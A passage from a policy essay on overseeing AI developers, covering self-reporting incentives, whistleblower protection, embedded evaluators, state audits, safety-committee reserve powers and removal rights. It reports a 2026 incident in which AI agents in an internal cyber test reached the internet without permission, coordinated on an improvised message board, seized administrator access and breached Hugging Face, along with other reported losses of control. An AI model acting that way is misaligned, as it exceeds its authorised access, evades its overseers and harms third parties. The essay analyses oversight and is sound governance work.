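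Extra inspections on their own achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes another experiment, in which the regulator doubled its inspection rate at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors had already been targeting plants they suspected of extreme pollution, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters. An inspector of AI developers would also need some idea of where to look, and the developer's own employees know that best.

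### Reports from inside the company

One way to get at what those people know is to make it worthwhile for the developer to confess. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how to do this without weakening deterrence in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose that a developer that keeps quiet about a breach has a chance p of paying a fine F. The enforcer can offer a lower fine, R, to any developer that reports itself. Confessing is worthwhile if

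R ≤ p × F

A developer facing a 20 percent chance of a $1.2 billion fine should be willing to confess and pay any R up to $240 million. If the enforcer sets R just below that, a breach still costs the developer about as much as before, so the threat deters almost as well. The enforcer also saves the cost of investigating developers that have confessed, and can act on the problem sooner.

Self-reporting can't replace the risk of getting caught, though. If the chance of detection is only 5 percent, a developer has no financial reason to pay more than $60 million to confess.

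The developer also has to know what it did. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company that monitors its own staff can create evidence against itself. If the fine for a breach is $1.2 billion and monitoring raises the chance of detection from 20 percent to 60 percent, the expected fine rises from $240 million to $720 million. A developer that cares only about fines may therefore decide not to monitor. An enforcer can counter this by treating the failure to monitor as a separate breach, and by reducing the fine when a developer's own monitoring revealed the problem.

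Reporting laws cover only the events they define. California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. From 2028, Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review.

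An employee may report a breach that the company doesn't disclose. If 20 people know about a breach and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 percent. People don't decide independently, since each may leave it to someone else, but small changes in how safe staff feel can have a large effect.

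California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. Its list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators. Illinois will require the largest developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals have made reports less likely, whatever the reason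 for them.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

Both patrols and alarms played a part in exposing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of who knew what. Around May 26, an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board during a test of hacking ability. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

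On July 5, a second alert led investigators to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. But responders had known about the message board since June 27, so the company had the information eight days before the second alert.

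The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of it at the time. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, reported it to law enforcement and published a disclosure on July 16. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

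On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken some of the same credentials, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

OpenAI's own tools produced three alerts in just over three weeks, but its staff did not connect the activity with Hugging Face until after Hugging Face published its disclosure. They might have made the connection anyway from the credentials they found on July 20. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. A company without the staff to notice the intrusion, or without logs to compare with OpenAI's, would have raised no alarm.

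Chain-of-thought monitors, which scan the reasoning a model writes out as it works, could also have helped. OpenAI had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the company's admission that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for.

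An earlier alert would also have needed someone willing to act on it. When the alert arrived on June 27, staff investigated, and the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It is not publicly known whether anyone passed those signals to the board-level safety committee.

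### The terms of the outside inquiry

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' terms of access as well as their findings. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no fee, though they used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

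OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the researchers on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered the models and their behavior, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The researchers could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own staff from using. They also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for data.

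Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 selected transcripts on their first two visits. After they noted how incomplete the set was and asked for more, OpenAI invited them back and provided an overlapping set of 1,196. Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no case of the model lying to them but said they could not rule this out.

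OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admitted that knowing the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected some of their judgments during drafting and redaction, although they stood by their substantive claims.

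The inquiry could therefore explain a good deal about the AI agents but very little about the people supervising them. The observation in May fell outside the period it covered. The decisions to let the test continue on June 27 and to restart evaluations on July 7 fell within that period, but none of its seven questions covered them. Almost everything the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI. The company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

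METR has asked for broader access in such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need, among other things, to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behavior. METR could do neither at OpenAI. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that the law should make companies submit to an investigation after any sufficiently severe incident.

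### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators can monitor the company continuously, and they may also hear from worried staff.

The first disagreement was over what the evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5 because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. One idea under discussion was to have a company employee observe the evaluators, which would protect secrets but might discourage staff from talking to them. Anthropic replied that the article did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to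 approve the full text of the evaluators' reports.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, gives the outside evaluator fairly generous access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them in public without revealing the withheld information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk.

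Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

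METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, although it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It has published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, partly because the survey Anthropic relied on had weaknesses. But a developer that doesn't pay METR can still restrict what it publishes. The following month, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

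OpenAI's agreements of November 16 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are more limited than Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to examine four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence behind a conclusion to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they do not have the access Altman pledged. OpenAI gives them some of its internal resources, depending on what it thinks each evaluation needs.

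The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In the Hugging Face inquiry, three researchers could not read a single week's records without help from AI, which lends his claim some support.

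The rights the companies have described cover access and publication, and none lets an evaluator stop a test or a release. An evaluator who had seen the June 27 alert could have urged OpenAI to halt the evaluation, but OpenAI would have decided whether to do so.

### Audits required by law

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual outside audits of AI developers' safety practices. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit of whether they followed their safety frameworks (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according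 to National Law Review. From 2027, the law also prohibits developers from making material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or their compliance.

A developer that commissions its own audit will presumably choose the auditor and pay the fee, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The state will see the unredacted report, which may help. But Gujarat's regulator also received the auditors' reports, and most of the violations were missing from them.

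| Reviewer | Who picks it | Who pays | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random assignment | A central pool | The regulator |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | The public, with redactions |
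| Illinois auditor from 2028 | The developer | Presumably the developer | The state in full, the public in summary |

The value of an Illinois audit will also depend on how much the auditor can see. AVERI, an auditing organization that supported the bill, argues that credible audits require deep and secure access to non-public information. Developers worry about leaks, and auditors need to keep their test questions secret because a developer that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see an outside evaluator's test prompts.

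Even a well-informed auditor may have little to check. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that the proposal's annual audits would test compliance with the developer's own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. The Illinois audits also use the developer's framework as their standard. If a framework leaves a decision to "holistic judgment", an auditor can confirm that executives made a judgment but has no standard for calling it wrong.

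California's SB 53 does not require outside audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to verify their claims, and recommends that California strengthen the organizations that do the assessing. Two bills introduced there in 2025 address this. SB 813, in its original form, would have the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, using audit methods from a plan the attorney general approves. Certification would be voluntary and would give the developer a defense against some lawsuits. Developers could choose among the approved organizations, which would have a reason to be lenient if they depended on developers' fees. An organization could withdraw its certification, which would remove that defense but would not stop the developer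 from releasing the model.

AB 1405 would require those who carry out AI audits under state law to enroll with a state agency, and it would let people report misconduct by an auditor. The bill would not itself require any developer to be audited, or decide who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether a release can go ahead.

A legislature could copy Gujarat's reform more directly. It could charge developers a levy, assign auditors at random from an approved list and pay a second team to repeat some of the audits. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few qualified evaluators and many have already worked with the leading developers. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five such developers, government-run assessments could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

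Government evaluators need access as well. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It could not properly verify that the final version fixed the problem, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI's federal proposal would require government evaluation before a release, but the evaluator would have no power to block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without its findings. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

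## Reserve powers: the right to approve, halt or take over

An evaluator who learns that a developer has broken a safety commitment can report it, but only someone with the right to intervene can stop the work. A reserve power lets its holder approve, halt or take over an agent's work in stated circumstances, while leaving ordinary decisions to the agent. Heads of state, shareholders and bank regulators hold such powers, and a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt the release of a model.

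### Emergency powers in government and company law

Australia's governor-general, who represents the monarch, can legally dismiss the prime minister but by convention acts on the prime minister's advice. In October 1975, the opposition used its Senate majority to delay the bills that fund the government, and Prime Minister Gough Whitlam refused to call the general election it wanted. On November 11, when the government had only a few weeks' money left, Governor-General Sir John Kerr dismissed him. Kerr made the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, caretaker prime minister on condition that he get the bills passed and call an election. The Senate passed them that afternoon. The House of Representatives voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved both houses, and Fraser won the December election by a landslide.

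Kerr gave Whitlam no warning, although a warning would have been a gentler use of the power and might have produced an election without a dismissal. In his memoir, *Matters for Judgment* (1978), Kerr explained that he felt unable to give one because Whitlam, the man he was overseeing, might have responded by asking the Queen to dismiss Kerr first.

He also depended on other people to act on his decision. Fraser was ready to govern, officials took instructions from the new ministers, and Whitlam fought the election instead of refusing to leave. King William IV, the last British monarch to dismiss a government, had less success when he dismissed Lord Melbourne's in 1834. Sir Robert Peel's replacement government could not win a majority, and Melbourne was back in office about five months later.

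British company law gives shareholders a milder power. Under the standard articles for private companies, the directors run the business, but shareholders have a "reserve power" to pass a special resolution ordering them to take or avoid a specific action. This needs 75 percent of the votes and does not undo anything the directors did before the vote. In the 1906 case *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame*, shareholders with about 55 percent of the votes told the directors to sell the company's assets. The directors refused, and the Court of Appeal sided with them because the company's articles required a three-quarters majority.

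Holders rarely use reserve powers, partly because the consequences for them can be severe. Kerr faced protests for the rest of his time in office and left early, in 1977, and no governor-general since has dismissed a prime minister. Holders also rarely need to use these powers, because an agent who expects them to intervene will usually give way first. A strong reserve power can therefore go unused for decades, but so can one that nobody takes seriously any more. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to know whether the agent ever changes its plans because of the power.

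### Who decides when the overseer knows less

The holder of a reserve power also has to know when to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model shows how a principal can have full formal authority but little real authority.

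Suppose a safety committee has the final say on how a developer releases a model. There are several possible plans, and some would be disastrous. The committee learns how good each plan is with probability E, and the developer learns this with probability e. If the committee knows, it picks the plan it likes best. If only the developer knows, it proposes its own favorite, and the committee accepts because the proposal is probably better than doing nothing. If neither knows, nothing happens. The developer therefore makes the decision in practice with probability

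(1 − E) × e

If a part-time committee has the legal right to decide every case but learns the facts in only 10 percent of them, and the developer independently learns them in 90 percent, then in practice the committee decides 10 percent of cases and the developer decides 81 percent. In the other 9 percent, neither knows enough to act.

If the committee investigates more, the developer may put less effort into finding out which plan is best, because that effort is wasted whenever the committee overrules it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent gathers less information as the principal becomes more likely to intervene.

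Suppose the developer gains 1 from getting its own plan and loses e²/2 from the work of learning the facts with probability e. Its best choice is then e = 1 − E. Suppose also that the committee values its own favorite plan at 100 and the developer's at an average of 80. The table leaves out what the committee spends on its own investigations.

| Committee learns the facts | Developer learns the facts | Developer decides | Nobody knows | Average value to the committee |
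|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 16% | 71 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 70 |
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 16% | 83 |

Here a moderately well-informed committee does worse than one that leaves everything to the developer. A committee that knows the facts half the time gets 70, but it would have got 90 if the developer had kept learning them every time. A committee does better than full delegation only if it learns so much that it hardly needs the developer's knowledge.

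This result depends on the two sides wanting similar things. If the developer's favorite plan were worth only 30 to the committee, the average value would be 30 with no investigation, 39 if the committee knew the facts 20 percent of the time, and 57.5 if it knew them half the time. Whether a safety committee should defer to management therefore depends on how far their interests diverge. People who think commercial pressure distorts management's safety decisions should want a more active committee than people who think the main problem is technical difficulty.

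The result also depends on what happens when neither the developer nor the committee knows the facts. Aghion and Tirole assume that nothing happens, but an AI training run continues until someone stops it, and a release may go ahead on schedule. Suppose the committee blocks any release that lacks evidence, and a blocked release hurts the developer as much as its favorite plan would benefit it. Learning the facts is then twice as valuable to the developer as it is under Aghion and Tirole's assumption. If the committee knows the facts half the time, the developer learns them every time instead of half the time. If the release instead goes ahead without evidence and gives the developer three-quarters of what its favorite plan would, the developer learns the facts only 12.5 percent of the time. A committee can therefore encourage testing by refusing to approve anything until it sees the results,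 whereas frequently overruling the developer discourages testing.

Aghion and Tirole found that the agent also gains real authority when the principal has too much to oversee or when decisions are urgent. Both conditions apply to part-time directors overseeing a company that rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it two days later.

### Automatic triggers for failing banks

A well-informed principal may still hesitate to act. In the 1980s, US regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 by limiting the regulators' discretion. Under prompt corrective action, which took effect in December 1992, a bank faces set restrictions as it loses capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything.

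The thresholds below are for total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets and for core capital as a share of average total assets (the leverage ratio). Regulators also apply two other risk-weighted measures, and a bank has to meet the thresholds for all four to stay in a category.

| Category | Total capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
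| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Pressure to raise capital or sell the bank, and limits on executive pay |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | (same test) | Normally a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

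A receiver takes over the bank to sell or close it. Even at this last stage, regulators can put off the takeover if they document why another course would be better.

The system seems to have encouraged banks to hold more capital. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001), in *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, found that banks raised their capital ratios in the system's early years without taking on more credit risk to compensate. Other capital rules changed around the same time, so the effect of the triggers is hard to isolate.

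The system performed disappointingly in the harder test of the 2008 financial crisis. In *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action cost the fund about as much, relative to their assets, as failed banks that had not. This comparison leaves out banks that avoided trouble because of the rules, but limiting the cost of failures was a central aim of the 1991 law.

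One weakness is that capital signals trouble late. A bank with $1 billion in assets and $50 million in capital is well capitalized on the leverage measure, but a single loss of $35 million would make it critically undercapitalized, skipping the categories in between. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized in March 2023, when customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed it the next day.

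A bank and its supervisor can also influence the number. In May 2008, the regulator of IndyMac, a large mortgage lender, let it count $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March, according to the US Treasury's inspector general. That kept IndyMac in the top category on paper, but it failed in July.

OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits partly resembles this system. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The thresholds would rest largely on perplexity, which outsiders cannot check. A trigger based on that figure would be open to the kind of adjustment that kept IndyMac well capitalized.

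An event may be a better trigger than a score. For example, a developer could agree that if an AI agent reaches the internet without permission, the test stops automatically until someone outside management approves a restart. Such a rule could have halted OpenAI's cyber evaluation on June 27, 2026, when the people on call decided there was no need to stop. It would also delay testing. If each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted to California had stopped a test for three days, the pauses would have totaled at least 240 days, though those in parallel tests would overlap. The prospect of such delays gives a developer a reason to look less hard for incidents, which is the same problem Jennifer Arlen identified with fines for companies that monitor themselves.

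### The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's reserve power relies on judgment instead of automatic triggers. It belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. A board resolution gave the committee its powers in September 2024, and California and Delaware made keeping them a condition of OpenAI's 2025 reorganization. Soon afterwards, the committee had four members and was chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, according to Fortune (2025).

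The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the nonprofit and the business to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Management therefore cannot answer an objection by showing that the model passed the company's tests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt a release.

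The nonprofit has separate reserve powers over the company's structure. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated public purpose, sell its material assets as a whole or create new shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to several of the most important changes. These powers protect the committee's position, since a sale or a new class of shares could otherwise weaken the nonprofit's control.

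On safety and security issues, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) benefits all of humanity. Directors therefore may not approve a risky release because a delay would cost investors too much, but they can approve one without breaching this duty if they sincerely believe that a delay would harm the mission, for example by letting a less careful competitor take the lead.

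Critics point out that OpenAI's description of its mission in a tax filing no longer includes the word "safely". Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofits, calls this a significant shift. The change may reflect the company's priorities, but its legal effect is less clear because OpenAI's agreement with California defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI promised in that agreement to leave the certificate's mission text in place through the reorganization.

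More seriously, the halting power explicitly covers only releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and one of the two models involved was unreleased, so a committee that acts just before release would have been too late. The committee's approval right may reach further, because the agreement says its oversight covers safety practices in the development and deployment of models. The Not For Private Gain coalition notes, however, that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The coalition asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

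Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with the whole range of safety and security issues. Fortune's examples range from help with weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that harms people's mental health. This wide scope gives the committee more formal authority, but its four members also have more to keep track of, which in Aghion and Tirole's model leaves more of the real authority with management.

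### What the committee can find out

Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board, can attend every board and committee meeting of the business. He receives everything that the business regularly shares with its directors, and anything else it gives them about AI safety and security. This access does not reveal facts that management has not passed on to the directors. Even the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board in early July 2026, so Kolter could have read every board paper without learning about it.

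The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions it had asked questions or sought more data before its final review, and some of those requests also delayed a release. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

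This is evidence of influence, and it fits the theory fairly well. Asking for data before approving a model gives the developer a reason to run the tests, since missing results can hold up approval. But Kolter's published testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were short and did little harm to the business. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the company would react to a long delay of an important product.

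The committee may also be short of staff. Its members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the business. The nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking but still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". *OpenAI Report Card*, by another group of critics, adds that the company dissolved Preparedness, one of its safety teams, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. If so, the committee may have fewer people inside the business to rely on.

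Under the agreement with California, the business must provide, free of charge, the staff, models and research that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for a team of engineers to rerun tests and search training records, and management would have weak grounds to refuse. In practice, though, most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business, so largely the same people would be making and receiving the request.

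Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9, 2026, adding to its expertise. According to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he helped pioneer the use of human feedback to train AI models, founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's center for AI standards. He attends the business's board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

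His appointment should raise the committee's chance of understanding what it is shown (E in the model) more than its chance of being shown the right things. A specialist may know which records to request, but he still has to request them from the company, which holds them all. One more part-time member also cannot read the transcripts of thousands of AI agents.

The committee's role before the Hugging Face attack is unknown. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his views.

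OpenAI's agreement with California requires an annual public report on its mission, which could fill some of these gaps. The Not For Private Gain coalition expected the first report soon after its September assessment. It asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its powers, what resources the committee had and how it learned of incidents. But the report only has to show progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply without disclosing any of this.

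California's lawsuit may be another way to get answers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the business. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. These claims are unproved. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Whatever the outcome, suing the holder of a reserve power gives the holder a reason to use it, because doing nothing now also carries a legal risk.

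### Who stopped work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026, and the public evidence suggests that management, rather than a body with a reserve power, made those decisions.

The two formal delays that Kolter described came before his testimony in May, so they cannot include the pauses that OpenAI announced that summer and autumn. OpenAI paused training in August after the Hugging Face attack and the finding that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Under the company's framework, the chief executive makes decisions such as this pause, and the committee can review them. OpenAI defines a model with Critical cyber capability as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI said that it paused training and evaluation again in September, and that this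 put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI attributed the September decision to the company as a whole, which could mean its executives, its directors or the committee.

Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. The committee has its halting power for cases like this, but management may have acted first. Here too, it is not publicly known whether the committee asked for the decision, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

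Anthropic, too, announced its pause itself. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, describes how the company halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's trust influences the company mainly by electing directors, and there is no public sign that it ordered the pause.

When executives pause voluntarily, they give some evidence that they take the danger seriously, but the pause doesn't show what would happen if they wanted to continue and the committee refused. The committee may still deserve some credit for a pause it never ordered. If executives expect it to reject a model, they can save time and embarrassment by withdrawing the model themselves, much as directors may give way before shareholders vote.

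The decision to resume is at least as important as the decision to stop, and even less is known about it. According to InternetUA, the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's, so it presumably approved that one or chose not to block it. OpenAI has not disclosed what evidence the committee saw or whether it set conditions. The committee's role in the restart of training in late August is even less clear, because its explicit power to halt covers releases, and the contract that might extend that power to training is secret. A regulator's decision would usually leave a fuller public record. The European Commission, for instance, can restrict a model under the EU's AI Act, and EU law requires it to give reasons.

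## Removal rights: replacing the people in charge

A removal right lets a principal dismiss and replace directors or executives, whereas a safety committee that blocks a release leaves the same executives in charge of the next one. The principal only has to decide that it no longer trusts the people responsible, and can do so without knowing which test the staff skipped or which training run was dangerous. Dismissals are rare, so most of the right's value comes from what executives do to avoid one.

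### How high to set the bar

In *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986), the political scientist John Ferejohn modeled how the threat of removal disciplines an agent. His principals are voters and his agent is a politician, but the model also fits a board and a chief executive. The voters see results but not how hard the politician worked or how favorable conditions were. They set a minimum standard for results and remove any politician who falls short of it. The politician learns the conditions before deciding how hard to work.

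Suppose an executive's result is effort multiplied by a number for conditions, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (ideal). Keeping the job is worth 10 units of effort. If the board requires a result of at least 5, the executive needs 5 units of effort in ideal conditions and 10 when conditions are at 0.5. Below 0.5, keeping the job takes more effort than it's worth, so the executive does nothing and accepts dismissal.

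| Bar | Chance the executive reaches it | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

A bar of 8 gets no more from the executive on average than a bar of 2, because the executive gives up at the outset four times in five. The value of the job is constant in these figures. In Ferejohn's full model, a higher bar also makes the job less attractive, which further weakens the threat of removal.

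A rule that removes the chief executive if an AI agent ever escapes a test would probably be too strict. OpenAI reportedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control, so an executive under that rule could expect to lose the job whatever precautions the company took, and would have little reason to spend money on containment. The voters in Ferejohn's model also see the true result, but a principal that relies on the developer's records may not.

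The strength of the threat also depends on how much better the job is than the executive's next best option. If keeping the job is worth 20 units of effort, the best bar is 10 and the average result doubles to 5. If a rival offers a job nearly as good, so that keeping this one is worth only 2 units, the best bar is 1 and the average result is 0.5.

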